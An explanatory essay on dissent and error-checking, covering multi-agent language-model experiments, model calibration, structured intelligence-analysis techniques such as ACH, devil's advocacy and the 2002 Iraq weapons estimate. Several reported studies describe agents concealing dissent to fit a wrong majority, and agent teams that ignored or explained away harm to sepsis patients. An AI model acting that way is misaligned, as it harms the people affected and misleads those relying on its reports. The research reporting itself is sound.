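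The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models, mainly on tasks where each agent held a private clue and only the pooled clues gave the answer. In each round, they recorded what each agent told the group and what it answered in a separate call when told that nobody would see. On three of the four benchmarks, the further a team's withholding rose above its own critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion. The result on the fourth was unclear. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

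Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but were still above their critical rates, because they internalised the majority's answer so readily. They also tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. The same models gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off. The experiments used short, structured messages between copies of one model, so a panel of different models arguing freely might behave differently.

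*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked inside the model rather than at what an agent says privately, which is still only another output. The study used questions with a hidden middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia?", where the step, Spain, is never mentioned. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

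Ni and Zou then used a tool that shows which words a model is poised to produce, and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated country. Among agents that had given in, the difference was 85 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model, 22 for the larger one and 24 for Gemma. It was only 3 for Llama, but rose to 25 when they hid the model's earlier answer from it. So an agent can state the majority's answer while still computing the premise of its own answer. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief.

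Silent dissent shows that a consensus can overstate agreement, but it isn't yet a usable mark of error. When copies of each model debated freely, votes read from the activations were no more accurate after the first round than the agents' stated answers. For the smaller Qwen model, the votes read from activations were right 71% of the time and the stated answers 76%. A much simpler precaution is to save every model's first answer before discussion starts and build the dissent report from those answers.

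The reasons for dissent can disappear too. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the facts of 1,754 ethical dilemmas and news issues among agents with opposing starting positions, and tracked which facts still appeared in any agent's output after three rounds. (*Minority Sentinel* has the same number of questions by coincidence.) Between 22% and 73% of the facts that mattered to the issue had disappeared, depending on the model and the format of the discussion. GPT-4.1 lost more than the other two models tested, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. On news issues, it lost 67.8% of the relevant facts with full discussion and 19.2% over three rounds without discussion.

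The facts that survived tended to be the more general ones. In the lawyer's case, "notice requirements may apply" would probably outlast the date in clause 14, which is the part the lawyer can check. Prompting agents to be stubborn maintained their disagreement but did little to preserve the facts, so a report could show that agents disagreed while omitting the facts behind their positions. Mixing model families helped more. A team of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a team of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues also tested the group on cases that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts, and the group got 19.2% of them wrong.

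An agent may also raise no objection because it never checked for problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had a safety target and a cost target, and no program could meet both. With three of the five models, the team's program caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's: 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less.

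In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or notice harm. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of the difference. The behaviours explained much less in a second job, a news recommender, where only Opus 4.7 showed a consistent link and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

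Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured how teams traded safety against cost, not how often the teams got facts wrong. Even so, a designer who wants a component's silence to be informative probably has to give that component the job of checking.

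### Confidence in numbers

GPT-5.6-sol rarely expresses doubt about its answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions from evidence, it stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it put 118 of 123 answers in the top confidence band (90% to 100%), and 22 of those were wrong. Four of the five answers it was less sure about were also wrong. Doubt from this model was therefore a strong sign of error, as far as such small counts can show, but it marked only 4 of the 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried, and its confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

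A model can usefully rank its chances of success even on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its stated probabilities separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.71, which is respectable given that it had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail.

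Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.103 and, unusually, was underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, and most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, so a service that switches to a new model has to check calibration again.

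How well stated confidence marks errors also depends on the task. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) asked nine open-weight models to review scientific papers and compared their scores with those of human reviewers. The models scored papers 3 to 5 points too high on a ten-point scale. Their stated confidence clustered between 0.7 and 1.0 whether their scores were close to the human ones or far off, so it didn't help identify bad reviews. Their confidence had ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 when they saw only the abstract, and seeing the full paper made them much more confident but not much more accurate.

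The models' errors were largest on low-rated papers, where a warning would have been most useful. Their scores were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, compared with about 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or higher. Human scores are an imprecise standard, since reviewers of the same paper typically differ by a point or more, but that can't account for errors this large. The nine models, which include gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, are old, and the result may not hold for models whose confidence better distinguishes their accurate scores from their inaccurate ones.

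### Confidence in words

The words models use to express confidence also give some indication of whether their answers are wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave 115 expressions the values that people assign to them, then checked whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedged more on wrong answers. The models did so in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that it tended to hedge more on correct answers. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's wording was a better guide to errors than two standard statistical measures of uncertainty, by about 5 points of AUROC, but such measures were often better elsewhere.

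Duan and colleagues got better results by fitting a value to each expression of confidence from the model's record of right and wrong answers, rather than from what people mean by the words. A service with enough checked answers could do the same and show the fitted percentage beside each expression.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, assign probabilities to 11 expressions of likelihood and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave higher values for the rest. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, and its value also varied most from model to model.

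The figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for models and 85 for people, so models place the two words about 5 points higher on average. These are the numbers models give for the words in isolation, and they don't measure how often claims that a model calls "likely" are true. Still, a reviewer who reads "likely" as people usually mean it would misjudge the model's meaning by only a few points, while one who took GPT-5.6-sol's 98% at face value would be off by 16 points.

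## Experiments on structured techniques for intelligence analysts

A warning that marks errors helps only if the reviewer can weigh it against everything else on the screen. Intelligence agencies teach structured techniques partly to help analysts do this. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, whose articles make up the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential. ACH would be easy to add to an AI review screen as a table with the rival answers across the top and the evidence down the side.

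### Adoption before testing

For years, analysts could choose whether to use the techniques. According to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, official reviews after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 led to reforms meant to remove bias from analysts' judgments, and a 2004 US law made the techniques mandatory. A 2009 US government primer says that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence.

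There was little evidence to cite. Heuer noted in 2009 that no US agency had the mandate or resources to test the techniques systematically. In 2014, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

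The early experiments were small and gave mixed results. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) said that a 2000 study by Robert Folker of the US Air Force found a significant advantage for ACH. But Folker ran two experiments, and Artner and colleagues point out that accuracy rose markedly in only one. In a 2008 study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) in participants with no experience of analysis, but not in those with some. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, add that some people in that study's comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it.

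### How ACH can pick the wrong answer

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps that an analyst could use to work out, for example, why a ministry's computer network has gone down.

The analyst first lists the possible explanations, ideally with colleagues from different backgrounds, and then lists the evidence, including assumptions and things that should have happened but didn't. The third step is to put the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and to work along each row asking how consistent that item is with each explanation. The analyst then removes items that fit every explanation equally well. (A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has.)

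In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and ranks the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them. The one with the fewest minuses is probably right. In the last three steps, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence, reports the relative likelihood of every explanation, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

The matrix below uses invented numbers. Each percentage is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation at the top of the column is true. The rating in brackets converts the percentage to a five-point scale: −2 for under 20%, −1 for 20% to just under 40%, 0 for 40% to 60%, +1 for above 60% and up to 80%, and +2 for above 80%.

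| | Equipment fault | Criminal hackers | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage began on an old server | 80% (+1) | 90% (+2) | 50% (0) |
| Many files have become unreadable | 60% (0) | 90% (+2) | 50% (0) |
| An unknown device logged in an hour earlier | 20% (−1) | 80% (+1) | 50% (0) |
| Nobody has demanded a ransom | 90% (+2) | 30% (−1) | 50% (0) |
| **ACH score (minuses only)** | −1 | −1 | 0 |
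| Score if pluses count too | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 57% | 37% | 6% |

An analyst using ACH counts only the evidence against each explanation, so the foreign state ranks first and the other two explanations tie. The evidence counts neither for nor against the foreign state, because each item is as likely to appear as not if a state was responsible. This rule favors explanations vague enough to fit any evidence. If the analyst also counts the evidence for each explanation, criminal hackers rank first.

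Bayes' rule uses all the numbers. If the four items are independent of each other once the cause is fixed, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the percentages in its column:

- equipment fault: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0605
- criminal hackers: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0389
- foreign state: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0063

Dividing each result by their total gives 57%, 37% and 6%. If the three explanations had started out equally likely, criminal hackers would have come first, also with 57%. The ACH ranking leaves out both the evidence in favour of each explanation and the fact that most outages are equipment faults, and its first choice is the least likely of the three, at 6%.

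In his chapter, Heuer calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst could also add a row for how common each kind of outage is. On the same scale, that row would count −1 against criminal hackers and −2 against a foreign state, which would put the equipment fault first. But ACH has no step for including starting probabilities, and few people who use it seem to add them.

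### The test on 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups. One group took a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used it on the test problem. The other group worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and they knew how common each of 12 traits, such as having a job, was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming independent evidence.

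ACH clearly helped with one part of this, which was telling which traits were informative. The ratings of analysts who used it had an average correlation of 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. This is a very large difference, about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.59).

The analysts who used ACH were no more accurate, though. Their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for those who didn't use it. That gap (d = 0.43) could easily be chance in a sample this small, so it is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

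In the group without ACH, analysts who did well at rating the traits also tended to do well at judging the tribes. The ACH group showed almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues didn't expect this result and want it replicated. If it holds up, a reviewer could learn from a screen which objection matters most without reaching a better verdict.

Dhami and colleagues studied the written work of the same 50 analysts, which helps to explain the first test's results but isn't a second independent test. Only 3 of the 25 analysts with ACH used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 without it. Nine of 25 analysts with ACH picked the right tribe as most likely, compared with 8 of 24 without it. ACH's central rule is to count only contradicting evidence, but 19 analysts in the ACH group also counted supporting evidence, and only five followed the rule.

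This was a hard problem for ACH. On the scale from the outage example, the 12 traits give every tribe a score of −7, so an analyst who followed the rule exactly would have had a four-way tie. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group had at least one tie, compared with 3 of 16 in the other group. The correct answer depends on the sizes of the tribes, and without them even Bayes' rule would narrowly rank the wrong tribe first.

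A defender of ACH could fairly object that real cases don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of explanations. Both papers argue that real cases are harder, and that there is no reason to expect a technique that fails on a simple problem to succeed on a messy one. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because part of the case for ACH is that it makes analysts think of explanations they would have missed. The experiment didn't test this benefit, since it gave participants all four explanations.

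### Correcting and averaging the analysts' numbers

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers improved accuracy much more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. They then averaged the corrected probabilities across all the analysts.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error per tribe (percentage points) |
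|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Random numbers, corrected | 21 |
| Individual analysts | 23 |
| Individual analysts, corrected | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 |

Correction alone cut the analysts' error by 35%, and correction plus averaging cut it by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more consistent didn't improve on a plain average.

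The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after correction. Averaging pulls scattered guesses toward the middle whether or not the guessers know anything, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But the analysts' average beat the flat 25% by a third. Averaging more analysts also ranked the tribes more and more accurately, which averaging random numbers never did. So the average reflected real knowledge that was hard to see in any one analyst's answer.

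Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) may even make individual judgments less useful for averaging. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. People playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. ACH made their probabilities less consistent with each other and no more accurate than those of a control group. Averages of the earlier judgments were more accurate than averages of the later ones, and the difference grew as more people were included.

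People using ACH in that experiment also tended to treat two clues that always occur together as two independent pieces of evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. A reviewer who sees three models agree could easily make the same mistake by treating their answers as three independent judgments, when the models' shared errors make them equivalent to only one or two.

Some evidence from working intelligence agencies suggests that combining judgments helps. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a classified prediction market, which pooled analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis on the same questions. However, Mandel (2019) urges some scepticism about the size of that advantage and whether pooling caused it.

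Another option is to train analysts in probability. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, asked analysts to estimate the probabilities of two alternatives and then choose one. Across eight problems, only 53% chose the alternative they had just rated more likely. After brief training with tree diagrams, 83% did. The training made analysts' choices more consistent with their own estimates, but this doesn't by itself show that they will be right more often.

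### Uncertain evidence and different layouts

A later experiment replaced the exact percentages with the kind of evidence analysts usually get. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 non-analyst Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence came from a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely" and from two informants graded for reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the experiment measured how consistent participants' answers were, including with their own earlier statements of what "likely" and the grades meant.

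ACH gave no advantage on any measure, and it may have made people slightly less reliable. When two cases had the same evidence with the names swapped, the probabilities that should have matched differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without (d = 0.20, on the edge of statistical significance). Evidence that should have had no effect also changed the scores. When a person had said that a type of informant was right half the time, such an informant's claim still had about 32% as much effect on the matrix as a claim from a perfect source. A worthless objection from an AI critic might likewise affect the scores simply because it has its own row.

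Heuer designed ACH partly to stop analysts from clinging to their first idea. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith tested this in 2019 with an intelligence scenario, and that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes how people interpret it. In a trial with 191 law students, those trained in ACH were as willing to look for evidence that might clear a suspect as those who had only read about bias, and about as sure of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH used its matrix.

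The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Psychologists gave 161 students and staff at a British university a task with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. They designed it so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis and people who considered contradicting evidence would choose the other. A third of the participants saw an ACH matrix with the hypotheses in columns, a third saw the same matrix with the hypotheses in rows, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

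Most people given the ACH matrix or the paragraphs chose the answer favored by the supporting evidence alone, while most given the turned matrix chose the other answer, possibly because reading along a row let them finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. None of the layouts made people more sensitive to how credible the evidence was. The experiment measured how people reasoned, not whether their answers were correct.

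The same researchers also questioned whether analysts need ACH. They gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without assigning them a technique. About two-thirds weighed both supporting and contradicting evidence, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer accordingly, compared with 33% of those who used only contradicting evidence.

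Another experiment suggests that the fixed order of steps hinders reasoning. Americans with degrees solved analytic problems in a web application, either unaided, with a technique that had a fixed sequence, or with a more flexible technique that let them choose the order. The flexible technique produced the best reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about ACH, because the fixed-sequence technique had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, and the experiment again measured the quality of reasoning, not accuracy.

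### What reviews and defenders say

Reviews of the research disagree about Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) but mostly agree about brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's view. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a random sample of studies and found moderate to strong evidence for all three techniques. It also concluded that weighing evidence matters more than looking for contradictions, the step ACH emphasizes, and that meeting face to face makes people less creative. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported both conclusions.

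A later article by Coulthart found ACH effective, but Mandel and colleagues said the studies behind it were too weak to support that conclusion. A 2023 review found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH. Another recent review, of six experiments, concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit, though parts of it might be useful. The newer reviews deserve more weight because they drew on better experiments. But Mandel is an author of several of those experiments and of the last review, so the results from Whitesmith and the law students are especially valuable.

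Defenders reply that the techniques have aims besides accuracy. Heuer argued in 2009 that the quality of the analysis is a better test than accuracy, because it is hard to say what counts as an accurate probability. The techniques are also meant to widen the range of possibilities that analysts consider and to leave a record that others can check.

Some evidence supports the defenders on breadth. Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from US agencies and found that 18 visibly used structured techniques. Those 18 covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. However, the researchers judged the range of outcomes themselves, from a small sample, and didn't check which reports' predictions came true. Most of the 18 used alternative scenarios, and none is described as using ACH. The 18 also dealt with open questions about the future,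 whereas a reviewer of AI output often checks something with a definite answer, such as whether clause 14 lets a client cancel.

The analysts' written work in Dhami and colleagues gives mixed support to the other claims. ACH made people more thorough. With it, 23 of 25 considered all 12 traits, compared with 17 of 25 without it, and 15 tested how their conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong, compared with one. But the matrix was a poor audit trail, because someone checking it afterwards would often have read reasoning that the analyst hadn't followed. Only 16 of 25 in the ACH group reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix, while in the other group, all 16 whose working could be compared with their conclusion were consistent.

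### A prediction for AI review screens

If AI reviewers behave like these analysts, putting the alternatives in a table won't by itself make their judgments more accurate. Suppose the lawyer's service put its two answers across the top of a table and the contract's clauses down the side. The lawyer would probably read more of the clauses and better understand which ones mattered, but d′ should stay about the same. Giving each answer its own row instead might discourage the lawyer from looking only for supporting evidence, but the evidence for this is one experiment with students and staff.

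Combining judgments statistically may work better. The service could adjust each model's probabilities for the rival answers to add up to 100%, average them across models and show the lawyer the result. Alternatively, it could average the judgments of two or three lawyers who had worked separately. Combining judgments should help less when they share the same mistakes, so averaging separate lawyers' judgments may help more than adding another similar model.

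## Devil's advocates and recorded dissent in human groups

Reviews of structured techniques rate devil's advocacy more highly than ACH. The name comes from the Catholic Church. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) recounts that the Church began in 1587 to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the traditional role in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic who had called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

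The designer of an AI review screen can similarly have one model attack every answer, or report objections only from models that reached a different answer by themselves. Experiments with groups of people give some idea of which works better. Records of real decisions, especially the 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons, show what can happen to a dissent after someone has written it down.

### Assigned and sincere objectors

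In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk as evidence that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions. But they point out that these techniques also structure the discussion, which could explain the improvement even if the dissent had no effect. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found more generally that conflict tends to improve analysis.

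The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if an objector is only playing a part. In the first of two experiments, people sat four to a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that they would all favour a low award. The arguments each participant read seemed to come from the other three people, but the experimenters had written them in advance. In some groups, everyone else agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases.

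Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that people facing a devil's advocate seem to convince themselves they were right all along. This conclusion rests on a comparison with sincere dissent, not with having no dissenter, so a devil's advocate may still be better than nothing.

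In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. The accomplice appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Some groups didn't know what the advocate thought, some knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, and some knew that the advocate believed the objections. What groups knew about the advocate's views made no difference. People who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the advocates, including the one known to believe the objections.

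Nemeth's explanation is that people discount a role-player because they can't be sure how the words relate to what the person believes, and they have no hope of changing the mind of someone who is acting. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

The "sincere" dissenters were also following a script, so the benefit came from participants' belief that the objection was sincere. If people reviewing AI decisions react the same way, a designer could change the effect of an objection just by changing how the screen describes its origin. But neither experiment measured accuracy. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, and a group with more ideas won't necessarily choose a better one.

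*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. The researchers varied whether groups agreed from the start or had a minority that really disagreed, and whether they used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real minorities did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, and differences in confidence helped to explain why.

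### When the dissenter is wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissent leads groups to the right answer. They had 135 groups of three students choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, each member saw only six of each candidate's ten attributes, chosen to make the best pilot look worse than the rest. The best pilot appeared to have three good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others four good and two bad. Members could find the right answer only by pooling what they knew.

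The researchers asked everyone for a private choice first, then put together groups with different patterns of disagreement.

| Group at the start | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members have the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

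Dissent helped even when every member was wrong. It multiplied the odds of success by 4.6, and having one member who was right multiplied them by 4.6 again. Groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than groups with a single dissenter.

The benefit of wrong dissent is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). In 1985, Stasser and Titus, who invented this kind of task, found no benefit from disagreement. Their groups with conflicting preferences succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members were steered toward the same wrong choice. But their way of creating disagreement hadn't worked well, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups based on people's stated choices. This meant they couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random.

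Videos of the discussions suggest that dissent made groups search more widely. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available information. One of these groups mentioned none, stopping once its members had stated their preferences and found that they matched. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. Dissenters who were right didn't make the discussion longer or more thorough than dissenters who were wrong. Groups with dissenters who were right probably did better because someone was already arguing for the best pilot.

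Dissent may also make it easier for others to disagree. In the interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that much of a majority's power comes from unanimity, and that one challenger "liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong. A reviewer working alone has no colleagues to conform to, but may still conform to a panel of AI models.

The pilot experiment shows that dissent can increase corrective overrides, but not how often a wrong dissenter would talk people out of a right answer. No group with incomplete information started with more than one member who was right, so changing the group's mind could do little harm. With the lawyer's service, where three out of four disputed answers are right, the harm from wrong dissenters could easily outweigh the benefit of corrections. Of the groups with a dissenter who was right, 38% still chose the wrong pilot.

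### A language model as the objector

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o raise objections in group chats. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and a "junior". The seniors would decide whether to give the junior a bonus. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option, such as promoting a candidate with a long record, and juniors to prefer a bolder one.

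Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the model posted a gentle counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this relay, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

When the AI provided counterarguments, the juniors were about 1.2 points more satisfied with the decision on a seven-point scale than without AI. They also felt about half a point less marginalised, but no safer about speaking up. One junior said that the counterarguments made the atmosphere more fluid and also prompted another look at the seniors' point of view, which is a reasonable effect for an objection to have but not the one the researchers intended.

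The relay backfired. Juniors who had it felt 1.4 points less safe than without AI, about one point more marginalised, 1.2 points less influential, and more rushed. They typed somewhat more, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Several had expected the AI to get their views a better hearing, but then saw the seniors ignore those views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The relay made sincere objections seem to belong to nobody, and the seniors discounted them much as Nemeth's participants discounted a devil's advocate.

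Groups sided with the seniors about 80% of the time, and the AI did little to change that. The experiment can't show whether the AI would help people catch errors, because groups chose between caution and ambition, with no right answer. It also tested each version of the AI with only 12 juniors. Still, the seniors' attitude is a bad sign for dissent reports, since every objection in one comes from a machine. But the answer under review comes from a machine too, so a reviewer has less reason to single out the objection for its source.

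### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a 92-page National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed.

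This dissent was easy to find because the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) mention it in their first paragraph and print it, with reasons, at the end. The main evidence for a nuclear program was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantity Iraq wanted, the way the tubes were tested, the lack of secrecy, and the opinion of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.

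INR's doubts about uranium were much less prominent. The statement that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore" appeared on page 24, but INR's view that the claims of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, at the end of an annex about aluminium tubes.

Two other dissents were each about a single point. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq was developing drones primarily to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

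All three dissents were closer to the truth than the majority view. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the failure, reports that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. But INR was partly wrong too, because it believed that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort. The key judgments contain no dissent from the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and those claims were also wrong. A reader who worried only about the disputed judgments would have missed these shared errors.

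### Who saw the dissent

*U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, an article from FactCheck, says few members of Congress read the full estimate with its dissents. In a later survey, described in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read it before the vote, and the offices of 38 said their senators hadn't. By then the war was an issue in a presidential campaign, so senators had reason to remember selectively. The 22 may also include people who skimmed it and never reached page 84.

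Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the version released to the public, which did not mention the dissents from INR, the Energy Department or the Air Force. The public version also dropped some hedges. For example, "We judge Iraq has" some biological agents became "Iraq has" them.

President Bush seems to have received INR's view in a one-page summary of the estimate. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that the summary went directly to him in early October 2002. According to the WMD Commission, the President's Summary, apparently the same document, included INR's judgment that the evidence indicated "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". If so, it is hard to blame the decision to go to war on the dissent being buried in a footnote. The dissent may still have influenced Bush's thinking, and the case for war didn't rest on nuclear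 weapons alone.

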